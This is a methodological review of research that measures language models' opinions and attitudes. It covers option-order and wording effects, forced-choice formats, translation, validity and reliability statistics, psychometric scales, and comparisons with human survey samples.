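In the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA, the answers of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics are spread most evenly across the options. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models resembled these groups most. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all their models matched poorly, have the least evenly spread answers among age and marital-status groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that option bias could also explain why post-training seemed to make models' answers more like those of liberal and educated people. Three post-trained Llama models broke the general pattern on the Pew items when the researchers used a single option order, but followed it when they averaged over orders.

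The link between similarity and evenness appeared on the census questions and also on opinion items from Pew and the World Values Survey. The census questions are an odd test in one respect, since they ask about "this person" without describing anyone, but the opinion items don't have that problem.

The models are a bigger limitation, because all 43 date from 2024 or earlier. Averaging over orders produces an even split only if the model chooses mostly by option letter. A model that chooses by content will favor the same answer in every order. The tiny order effects for GPT-5.6 Sol and Llama 4 Scout suggest that some current models choose by content, though one item isn't enough to establish this. But any model with near-even answers, old or new, will seem to resemble divided groups, which is how Mongolia came second in Liu and colleagues' ranking.

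### Different words for the same question

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answer options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places the respondent on two scales, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger and colleagues kept the statements and options but used ten versions of the question that came before them. One version asked for the model's "opinion" on the statement and another for its "view".

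GPT-3.5 switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Each model's two most distant results were further apart on the compass than Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as the quiz's makers had placed them in 2020. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings.

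Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion using mostly larger models. They had GPT-4 write about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on topics from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. Their measure of inconsistency, a relative of the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 when the answers to all the paraphrases match and about 0.46 when a yes-or-no answer flips completely. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people or more so, and were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones.

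This comparison favors the models because Moore and colleagues had probabilities for the models but only plain answers for the people. If a person says yes to one wording and no to another, the inconsistency is the full 0.46. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 40%, its likeliest answer has also changed, but the inconsistency is only about 0.07. This may also help explain why they found base models mostly more consistent than post-trained ones, since a model that stays near 50–50 on every question will get a low inconsistency score.

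Chidichimo and colleagues avoided this problem by counting exact matches. They gave current models some of Moore and colleagues' questions without assigning them a persona, so the results concern default answers. People gave matching answers to paraphrases about 85% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 90%, and the other eight models 100%. Matching would have been easier if a model answered several paraphrases in a single reply. Still, these models were much more consistent than GPT-3.5, and instability under rewording no longer looks like a general property of language models, at least for short yes-or-no questions.

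Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared rewording with other changes. They gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families three sets of questions with correct answers and three sets of opinion or value items, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. For each item and type of change, they calculated the share of versions that got the most common answer, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed.

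| What changed | Questions with a correct answer | Opinion and value items |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Small spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

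Rewording the questions had little effect on the answers, but changing the layout and labels had more, especially on opinion items. Kamal and colleagues suggest that when a question has no correct answer, a model may use these details as cues for how to respond.

The figures for option order look implausibly low. A model that knows the answer should choose it in any order and score close to 1, and models from these families usually get most questions of this kind right. A score of 0.485 looks more like the result of comparing some answers by letter after the options had moved. Kamal and colleagues may well be right that order is the most disruptive change, but the margin is probably smaller than they report.

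Survey researchers have long documented how wording also affects people's answers. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether it affects models in the same way, using 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to shift people's answers, and others in ways that people ignore, such as typing errors. The nine models generally failed to react as people do, particularly after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Even when a model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, they also shifted in response to changes that don't affect people.

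Those models are now outdated, but the test is still the right one for simulated respondents because it checks both whether a model reacts to the same changes that people do and whether it reacts too much.

### Forced choice and free text

The standard Political Compass Test requires an answer and has no neutral option. Ten of the 12 papers that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. Without such a prompt, none of the ten models tested gave a valid answer to more than 76% of the statements, and four gave no valid answers. In a sample of the invalid answers, 95% included a disclaimer that the model can't have opinions and 63% gave arguments for both sides, but only 6% were refusals.

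The researchers then tried increasingly forceful prompts, up to "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". These got more valid answers from some models and fewer from the Llama 2 models, and had almost no effect on GPT-4. A side that a model takes only under pressure is weak evidence of what it would tell an ordinary user.

To compare multiple-choice answers with free text, Röttger and colleagues kept the statements but removed the answer options. They asked the models for text with a clear stance, such as a blog post or an opinion piece, and had GPT-4 classify the stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement.

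Changes in only one direction look more like an effect of the format than different opinions. The models may tend to agree when they choose from a list, or to disagree when they write an argument. Because many of the quiz's statements have a political slant, either tendency also shifts the model's apparent politics. Most of the changes on the economic scale moved the model to the right, and most on the social scale moved it towards libertarianism. Moore and colleagues found a smaller gap between the two formats, with most models only somewhat less consistent in free text.

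Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people use them and limiting claims to the setting tested. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the forced-choice Political Compass Test, because its experiments involve millions of answers and free text would take too much computing. It also cites evidence that models lean the same way politically across many questionnaires. These are fair reasons to use forced choice to study the direction of a model's politics, but not to predict what the model will write about one issue.

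Adding a neutral option can change a conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality, based on choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues had the same model compare lives in every pair of 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with that option in the middle.

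Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely created the preferences. Post-training may instead have taught the model to choose neutrality when it can, in which case forced choice exposes a real underlying leaning. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. Either way, reporting only the forced-choice result would leave out that the model treated all the lives as equal when allowed to.

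Asking for reasons can affect a model's answers as much as the options do. In another of their experiments, models rated pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. On a scale from −1 to 1, asking for a rationale before the rating moved the average preference by 0.77 when the letters differed in long-term versus short-term orientation, but by only 0.02 when they differed in attitude to hierarchy. So a researcher can't correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating.

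### The same item in another language

Translating a question changes its wording, so part of any difference in the answers may come from the translation and not from the language. Established surveys reduce this problem because they have official translations. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's population. The survey also reuses earlier translations of repeated items, and its latest wave covers more than 50 languages.

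*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft by Han and Liu, used 260 survey items in their official English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese versions, which are for the United States, mainland China and Taiwan respectively. Han and Liu gave the items to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek Chat v3, and ran each one 300 times per language. The simplified Chinese set was smaller because the survey had left out some sensitive questions in mainland China.

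The divergence between a model's response distributions in two languages was close to zero for most items and large for a minority. Responses differed more between English and either form of Chinese than between the two forms, which is unsurprising because they are mainly two scripts for one language.

Han and Liu then mapped the 12 combinations of model and language, placing those with similar answers close together. The answers clustered more by language than by model. For example, GPT in Chinese was closer to DeepSeek in Chinese than to GPT in English. This can happen even with near-zero divergence on most items, because a minority of items that shift in the same way for all four models is enough to separate the languages on the map. A researcher who picked only a few items could therefore find almost no language effect or a very large one.

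Moore and colleagues found large models relatively consistent across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They used GPT-4 translations and had no human comparison, because bilingual participants are hard to recruit. So there is no figure, like the 73% for repeated items, for how much people's answers normally change between languages. All four languages are also well represented online, and results might differ for smaller languages. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compares Lithuanian with English, but for simulated respondents.

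Switching languages didn't make the models answer like local people. Han and Liu placed models and survey respondents on a common ideological scale, and in all three languages the people were clearly separate from every model. In an experiment that put a short persuasive text before the items, conservative texts moved the models' answers most in English, and liberal texts moved them most in simplified Chinese.

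## Comparing different questionnaires on the same attitude

All the tests so far keep the same items and vary their presentation. A harder test is to replace the whole questionnaire. Pew's 2017 and 2023 items on guns have no answer options in common, but both sets should reflect a person's attitude to gun control. If a model has something like this attitude, its scores on the two sets should agree.

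Convergent validity is agreement between different instruments meant to measure the same thing. To test it, a researcher gives two questionnaires on the same attitude to a few dozen models and correlates the two sets of scores. If the models that score high on one questionnaire also score high on the other, the correlation will be close to 1.

Parallel forms are versions of one questionnaire that a researcher has built to be equivalent, so agreement between them counts as reliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies this idea to prompts that mean the same thing. Convergent validity is a stricter test because the two instruments may differ in content, format and origin.

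A high correlation between two questionnaires doesn't by itself show that they measure the same attitude, because a model that tends to agree with any statement will score high on every questionnaire that counts agreement, whatever the subject. Researchers therefore also check discriminant validity, or whether measures of different attitudes correlate less than measures of the same one. *Plausible but Not Valid* makes this check on simulated respondents.

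### The multitrait-multimethod table

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed making both checks in one table. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates every score with every other. In the invented example below, 40 models answer questionnaires on gun control and immigration. In one method they agree or disagree with statements, and in the other they choose between two policies. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

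| | Guns, agree–disagree | Immigration, agree–disagree | Guns, policy choice | Immigration, policy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, agree–disagree | (0.80) | | | |
| Immigration, agree–disagree | 0.50 | (0.85) | | |
| Guns, policy choice | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.75) | |
| Immigration, policy choice | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.70) |

Measurements of the same attitude by different methods correlate at 0.60 for guns and 0.55 for immigration. Campbell and Fiske wanted these correlations to be well above zero and to exceed the correlations between different attitudes, both when the methods differ (0.20 and 0.25) and when the method is the same (0.50 and 0.30).

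This table only just passes. The two attitudes correlate at 0.50 when both questionnaires use agree–disagree statements and at 0.20 to 0.30 otherwise, which suggests that the statements partly measure a habit of agreeing. A researcher who used only such statements would have greatly overestimated how closely the two attitudes are related.

Correlations across models show only whether different questionnaires rank the models similarly. In the earlier example, models X, Y and Z kept the same ranking on questionnaires 1 and 2, but the direction of their gap with the public reversed. A claim that models in general lean left therefore needs a separate check of whether they fall to the left of the public on each questionnaire.

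### Correcting for unreliability

Random noise in either score lowers the correlation between them. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904:

corrected r = r / √(rel1 × rel2)

Here r is the observed correlation, and rel1 and rel2 are the reliabilities of the two instruments. For gun control in the table, 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.60 / 0.775 = 0.77. The square root is the ceiling, the highest correlation the researcher could expect to observe if both questionnaires measured exactly the same thing. The observed 0.60 is 77% of this ceiling, which also happens to be 0.77.

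Correcting a correlation for measurement error matters most when one measure is unreliable. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared how wordy models said they were with how wordy people judged them to be. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.31, so the observed correlation could be at most about 0.55. It was 0.40, or 0.71 after correction.

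Spearman's formula corrects only for random noise. It doesn't remove the effect of a model agreeing with every statement, which raises both the correlation between two questionnaires and their apparent reliability. The researcher also has to use the right kind of reliability. Rerunning an identical prompt can give a reliability near 1, in which case the formula changes almost nothing, even if a paraphrase would have changed the answers a lot. The correction also scales up the uncertainty along with the estimate.

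### Why a few dozen models are weak evidence

The uncertainty in a correlation across models is usually large. If 25 models give a correlation of 0.40, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.69. Contreras had 25 models and calculated that about 50 would be needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true correlation were 0.40. Asking each model more times doesn't help much, because it makes each score more precise without adding any models.

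These calculations also assume that the models are independent, but models from one developer share training data and post-training methods. Suppose a study has 30 models, ten from each of three developers, and one developer trains its models to reject any negative statement about a social group. Those ten models will score low on both a sexism scale and a racism scale. The two scales may then correlate strongly across all 30 models even if they are unrelated within each developer's ten. The effective sample size for this correlation is closer to three than to 30.

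Researchers can test for this by removing one developer's models at a time. When Contreras did so, most groupings of items held, but the verbosity grouping changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

### Many political tests, one kind of question

In the first large comparison across questionnaires, *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests ten times each to 24 chat models in December 2023 and January 2024. Scores typically varied by only about 7% of their average between retakes. Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most models as centrists.

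This was useful evidence at the time because critics could no longer blame the left-leaning result on one badly designed quiz. But popular political quizzes mostly ask for a reaction to a short general statement, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms Rozado had many instruments but roughly one method. The instruments can also share a weakness. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that 8 Values, another of the 11 instruments, shares the Political Compass Test's sensitivity to prompt wording.

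*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) used three political orientation tests and three methods that analyse free text. The first method compared the vocabulary of models' policy proposals and commentary with that of Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress. The second used GPT-4o mini to classify the political leaning of the policy proposals, and the third used it to classify the tone of texts about 290 public figures. The tests and all three methods placed chat models left of centre on average. The tests placed base models near the centre, but their free text leaned slightly left. Rozado suspects that the tests missed a mild leaning because base models often answered them incoherently.

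So the direction of chat models' answers stayed the same under a real change of method, but not under a more recent one. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of parliament on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. Barmettler also compared nine leading models' votes on 48 Swiss referendums with the parties' recommendations. The models read the official summary of each proposal and voted yes or no. One of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused almost every time, which left eight.

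On Smartvote, these eight models generally agreed more with parties further to the left. The rank correlation between how far right a party was and how much a model agreed with it averaged −0.77. On the referendums, this correlation was higher for all eight models, averaging +0.34, and five of them agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party.

Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but give cautious answers about concrete changes. Grok voted yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that tends to reject change will agree with them less without becoming conservative.

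The shift towards the centre could have other causes. The two instruments cover different issues, and one has four answer options while the other has two. Models may also remember the results of past referendums, and GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 98% of the time. Barmettler argues that memory can't account for the shift, but it could if centrist parties were usually on the winning side. Agreement with the results didn't clearly drop for votes held after a model's release, but there were only eight such votes for each of the two models Barmettler describes.

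Barmettler also tested whether the models furthest left on Smartvote were furthest left on the referendums. The rank correlation was −0.25, but with eight models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.55, so we can't tell whether the ranking is stable. The evidence for the shift in direction is much stronger, and is reason enough to limit the claim that "models lean left" to the kind of question it was based on.

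### Borrowed scales for sexism, racism and morality

Psychologists develop and test their scales more carefully than makers of internet quizzes do. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether three established scales work for 17 models. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory separately scores hostile sexism, such as the belief that women want to control men, and benevolent sexism, which portrays women as pure and in need of protection. The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale measures prejudice against Black Americans. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight someone gives to care, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity.

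To test reliability, the researchers reworded every item and gave both versions to the models and to 150 Americans. Most models gave the same answer to both versions about as often as people did. Consistency was weakest on the racism scale, where the two smallest Gemma models fell below the normal human range in every run. Changing a colon to a question mark at the end of the prompt had little effect, but reversing the answer options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism scale.

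To test convergent validity, Jung and colleagues checked whether three correlations they expected from theory and studies of people appeared across models.

| Pair of scores | Expected from people | Found across models |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism and racism | Moderate, positive | 0.47 |
| Authority and benevolent sexism | Weak to moderate, positive | 0.43 |
| Fairness and hostile sexism | Weak, negative | −0.37 |

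The researchers concluded that the expected relationships hold in language models. All three correlations have the expected sign, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. With 17 models, the 95% interval around 0.47 runs from about zero to 0.78, and the intervals around the other two correlations also include zero. Sixteen of the 17 models come from four developers.

Jung and colleagues also didn't run the test in the invented table above, because they compared sexism with racism, which is a different attitude, rather than comparing two sexism scales. They also didn't predict which pair of scores should be unrelated. A habit of agreeing can't explain the negative correlation between fairness and hostile sexism, since it would raise both scores. But training to give socially approved answers could produce all three results. A model with more of that training would score lower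 on sexism and racism and higher on fairness, whether or not the scales measured three separate things.

The scores also did not predict the models' behaviour in related tasks. Models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to use more gender-stereotyped language in reference letters and to recommend more unequal neighbourhoods to Black and white users. The correlations for morality were negative or weakly positive. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questionnaire items may trigger safety-trained responses that ordinary requests don't.

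### The same valuation in two formats

Attitude scales rarely share a unit, so researchers usually have to compare rankings. But when economists want to know what people would pay for something that isn't for sale, such as cleaner rivers, they can ask people to vote yes or no on a stated tax or to name the highest tax they would accept. Both questions give an amount in dollars, so the results can be compared directly.

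Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave a published survey about water quality in three American river basins to six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They told each model to advise a household, reasoning that a person may have odd preferences, but an adviser who recommends a lower maximum payment for a plan that provides strictly more has made a mistake. Each model voted on nine plans at ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years, ten times at each level. A plan's valuation was the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes.

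In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even when a household with an income of $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. When the models were instead asked for the highest acceptable tax, Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 depending on the plan, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200.

Alexander and Kling had earlier asked the open question about a household with an income of $100,000. The difference in income makes the conflict worse, because a richer household should be willing to pay more, not less. The open answers weren't stable either, since letting Haiku reason before it gave a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8.

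A bias towards "yes" might explain the votes, but the researchers haven't yet tested this by swapping the order of the options. If so, the open question gives the better estimate. Someone who used only the vote would have reported that Haiku values clean water at more than $3,000 a year.

The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did better. They almost never voted yes at $3,000, and they never valued a region below the smaller area it contained, which Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did in five of eight comparisons. But Alexander and Kling asked only the four older models the open-ended question, so we don't know whether the newest ones would give the same value in both formats. The newest models' valuations were also about four and six times the human averages. Alexander and Kling point out that a model can pass these tests by answering coherently without its answers being correct.

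### Scales built from models' own answers

One possible explanation for these failures is that researchers have borrowed the wrong scales. A psychological scale is a set of items whose answers correlate across people. Statements about worrying and about feeling tense belong on one scale because people who agree with one tend to agree with the other. Models differ from each other largely because developers trained them differently, and training can lead a model to agree with one of these statements but not the other. A total score then mixes several unrelated tendencies, and a small change to the prompt can change the score. Psychologists had the same trouble when they took questionnaires from one culture to another, and some responded by developing new scales within the group they were studying.

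In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) took the answers of 50 language models to 45 questionnaires designed for humans and looked for items whose answers correlated across models. They found two groups of items. Scale A covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and dubious ambitions, with items such as "Gaining power is one of my ambitions." Scale B covers warmth, pleasure, absorption and meaning, with items such as "Even little things can make me happy."

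The theory's two processes are both effects of post-training. Post-training teaches models to describe themselves as warm and engaged, which raises B. It also teaches some models to deny unsettling experiences, which lowers A, though the same models readily attribute these experiences to a simulated person. Plisiecki and colleagues treat the scores as facts about training and self-description, not as evidence that a model feels anything.

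They then wrote three forms of the questionnaire that share no text, each with 24 items per scale. The first uses original human items, such as "Unable to relax". The second paraphrases them ("I find it hard to relax"). The third covers the same topic with new statements, such as "My body often stays wound up even when nothing is wrong."

Across 41 models, scores on different forms of the same scale correlated at 0.84, while scores on different scales correlated at 0.27. The reliabilities were between 0.82 and 0.94, so correcting for them would raise the 0.84 to roughly 0.93. When the researchers repeated the original items eight months after the first collection, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.93.

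Single items were much less stable. The same item, asked eight months apart, correlated with itself at only 0.56 on average. A scale can be stable when its items aren't, because much of the noise averages out. The Spearman-Brown formula, given earlier for two halves, extends to k items that correlate with each other at r on average:

reliability = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With 24 items and an average correlation of 0.36, the result is 0.93.

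To find which items divided the models most, Plisiecki and colleagues also compared how much the models differed on each item when answering as themselves with how much they differed when simulating a typical person. This pattern largely changed when the items were reworded. Its correlation with the original pattern was 0.54 for the same wording, 0.39 for the paraphrases and 0.11 for the new statements. A researcher who finds that models differ sharply on one item may therefore have found something specific to that item's wording. The two scales remained stable because they don't depend on any single item.

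Yea-saying probably inflates the 0.84 somewhat, since models that agree more in general score higher on scale A. But it can't be the whole explanation, because A and B correlate at only 0.27. Agreeing raises the score on most items of both scales, so a pure habit of agreeing would have made them correlate with each other almost as strongly as each did with itself.

The format is a more serious problem, because all three forms ask for a number on a rating scale. In a study that shows why this matters, Contreras wrote 240 statements about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing requests, and found five groups of items whose ratings were correlated across 25 models. Scales built from these groups had reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.97. On a standard human personality test with the same five-point format, the same models' answers had reliabilities of 0.63 to 0.80 for four traits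 and 0.17 for extraversion.

Contreras's scale for boldness had a reliability of 0.93, and the human scale for openness had 0.78. Both have ten items, so length doesn't explain the difference. Selection explains some of it, because Contreras kept only the 100 statements that grouped well. Even so, the difference is direct evidence that borrowed human scales are less reliable in models than scales built from models' answers.

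Contreras also wrote 60 short scenarios in which the model picks one of four possible replies to a user. They covered the same 12 topics as the statements, from apologising to hedging. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.07, although they should have ranked the models similarly. Unreliable scenarios can't fully explain this, because even if both measures had a reliability of only 0.50, the corrected figure would be −0.14. Some of the 12 topics may have been poor groupings, since the analysis later rearranged the statements into five scales. Still, the result leaves open whether Plisiecki and colleagues' 0.84 would hold if the models made choices instead of giving ratings.

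Scales built from models' answers also fit only the kind of model they came from. Plisiecki and colleagues tested a second sample of 206 models for measurement invariance, which means that an instrument measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. Invariance did not hold between base models and post-trained models, mainly because of scale A. The theory predicts something like this, since it treats the two scales as products of post-training, but the result means that a future training method could make the scales obsolete.

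For someone studying opinions, the larger drawback of these scales is losing the comparison with humans. The scales measure how models describe themselves, and a group of items chosen because it distinguishes between models may not distinguish between people. A researcher who wants to know whether a model supports gun control more than the public does still needs items that the public has answered.

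## Changing the human population used for comparison

Even with a fixed set of items, a researcher has to choose which people to compare the model with. Many studies use several human samples. When a study uses the model's default answers, adding a sample changes the comparison but not the answers, so it isn't a further test of the model, though it is easily mistaken for one.

Suppose a model scores 3.6 on a five-point scale of support for stricter gun laws, and two human samples average 3.0 and 3.4. The gap is 0.6 against one sample and 0.2 against the other. If m is the model's score and a and b are the two averages, the change in the gap is:

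(m − a) − (m − b) = b − a

The gap fell by 0.4 because the two groups of people differ by 0.4, and it would have fallen by the same amount for any other model. An error in the model's score carries over into every comparison, and adding more human samples would not reveal it. If averaging over option orders would have given the model a score of 3.3, both gaps are 0.3 too large, and the smaller one should be −0.1.

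The researcher can still claim that the model scored above both samples. The strength of this claim depends on how the researcher chose them. Only a group that scores above 3.6 can overturn it, so a third sample of similar students would add little, while a sample of gun-control campaigners would test it seriously. Averaging the two samples to 3.2 and reporting a gap of 0.4 is less informative because it hides that one group scored almost as high as the model.

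Claims about which model is closest to people are less stable. If a second model scores 3.1, it is closer than the first to the sample averaging 3.0 (0.1 against 0.6), but further from the sample averaging 3.4 (0.3 against 0.2). Changing the human sample therefore reverses which model is closer to the public, even though both models' scores stay the same.

### Why human surveys disagree

Chance alone produces some disagreement. In a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error for a share p is:

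margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

A poll of 1,000 people who split evenly has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and two such polls can easily differ by 4 points. That margin assumes random selection, so it doesn't cover the bias in an opt-in panel. Interview mode also affects results, because people are often more willing to admit an unpopular opinion on a web form than to an interviewer.

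The answer scale can also make a difference. The European Social Survey, a long-running survey of about 30 countries, tests this on some of its climate questions by randomly giving each respondent a version with a scale from 0 to 10, 1 to 5 or 0 to 4. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond chance comes from the format.

The year and the country are easier to overlook, because a dataset's name usually doesn't include them. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) points out that the World Values Survey wave that most studies of models use ran from 2017 to 2022, and that some of the interviews took place during the Covid-19 pandemic. A model released in 2026 may differ from those respondents partly because people have changed their minds since.

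A researcher who wanted to know whether a model is more positive about AI than the public could get opposite answers from different surveys of Americans. In *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026), Hedrih describes an online study in which most people were optimistic about AI and rejected extreme negative views of it. But according to figures that the podcast host Wiblin published with an interview, 56% of the public is highly concerned that AI will lead to job losses, and only 13% would trust AI with important decisions. These results can both be true, since someone may dismiss an AI takeover and still fear for their job.

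Different groups can also disagree widely on the same question. In Wiblin's figures, 25% of AI experts are highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public, and 51% of experts are willing to trust AI with important decisions, a 38-point difference from the public. If a model put 40% on being highly concerned about job losses, its figure would be 16 points below the public's and 15 points above the experts'. Either gap is several times the sampling error of a good poll and would support a claim about how the model compares with that one group. A claim that the model is more or less worried than people in general requires the gap to be in the same direction across the groups that could reasonably represent people in general.

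### Three samples on artificial general intelligence

In *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues*, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) compared models with three groups of people on attitudes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across all domains. They wrote 39 items on topics such as excitement, trust, jobs and loss of control, each scored from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). They gave the items to seven models on three consecutive days around New Year 2024.

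Two of the human samples, of 134 and 132 mostly young people, came from university networks in Serbia. The third was 71 members of an international futurist community, who were older and often had doctorates. None was a random sample of any country's population.

| Model or sample | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.11 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.78 |
| PPLX 70B | 3.55 |
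| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.52 |
| Bard | 3.32 |
| Futurist community | 3.09 |
| University network 1 | 3.07 |
| University network 2 | 2.75 |

All seven models scored above all three human samples, so the gap had the same direction in all 21 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, because they reuse seven model scores and three human averages from a single questionnaire. But the finding is solid for GPT-4 within these samples, because its score was 1.03 above the highest human average, three times the difference between the highest and lowest human averages.

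Bard scored only 0.23 above the futurists, while the human samples differed from each other by up to 0.34. If a fourth sample scored as far above the futurists as the futurists scored above the second university network, its score would be 3.43, which is above Bard and below the other six models. Bard's answers also shifted by 12 points out of a possible 195 over the three days, or 0.31 per item, which is more than its distance from the futurists. Bojić and colleagues did not retest the people, so there is no comparable figure for humans.

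The futurists scored almost the same as one of the university networks, although one might expect them to be unusually keen on AGI. The two university networks differed by 0.32. This is unlikely to be chance, because even if individual scores had a standard deviation of a full point, the difference would be about 2.6 standard errors. One of these networks was 57.5% male and the other was overwhelmingly female, which may have contributed, but the researchers didn't test this. If two student-heavy samples from one country can differ this much, we can learn little from three samples about the range across humanity.

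The human average of 2.97 is also almost exactly the average that random answers would produce on this scale. A model that tends to pick high numbers regardless of the question would therefore look more optimistic about AGI than people, unless a high number meant a negative view of AGI on enough of the items. Bojić and colleagues gave all the models the same wording and formatting, and didn't reverse the scale to check for this tendency.

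They suggest that GPT-4's score might reflect the outlook of OpenAI, whose stated mission concerns AGI, and contrast it with the lower score of Mixtral, an open model. But Mistral 7B is also open, comes from the same company as Mixtral, and scored within 0.01 of GPT-4. The three open models in the table (Mistral, Llama and Mixtral) averaged 3.86, compared with 3.74 for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard. Bojić acknowledges in *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* (Springer Nature Communities) that the study did not demonstrate deliberate manipulation.

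The journal version appeared on 23 April 2026, more than two years after the tests. In September, *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) presented the result as a finding about popular AI programs. By then, readers had assistants several generations newer than those tested, and the study contains no evidence about them.

### Country against class, education and religion

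Most international comparisons treat a country's average as its population's view. Wightman and colleagues asked whether this hides larger differences within countries. They used the 2023–24 wave of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, and considered 15 social characteristics, including education, income, religion and age.

The researchers asked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, questions about values and opinions. Each model answered each question 20 times in English, in free text, and the researchers kept the most common answer. Keeping only that answer hides a large difference in how consistent the models were. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all its runs on 77% of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. The main analysis leaves out eight questions that at least one model never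 answered.

Unlike OpinionQA's measure, theirs compares a model with each individual:

similarity = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

Someone who rates their trust in the European Parliament at 7 on the 0 to 10 scale has a similarity of 1 − 2/11 = 0.82 with a model that answers 5. The researchers averaged this similarity over the questions for each person, then over the people in each group and over the ten models. They weighted respondents to make each national sample representative, but chose not to give large countries extra weight, which would have made the European average depend more on countries like Germany and less on countries like Estonia.

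| Group with higher similarity | Group with lower similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People least comfortable on it | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

How closely people's answers matched the models' differed more between Sweden and Bulgaria than between groups within any one social characteristic. The gap between the two countries was about half an option per question on a five-point scale, or one option on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap between women and men was a twentieth of an option on a five-point scale. People with more education, higher incomes and more interest in politics matched the models better, and religious people matched them worse. The result for age depended on the model, so the average over all ten models is misleading.

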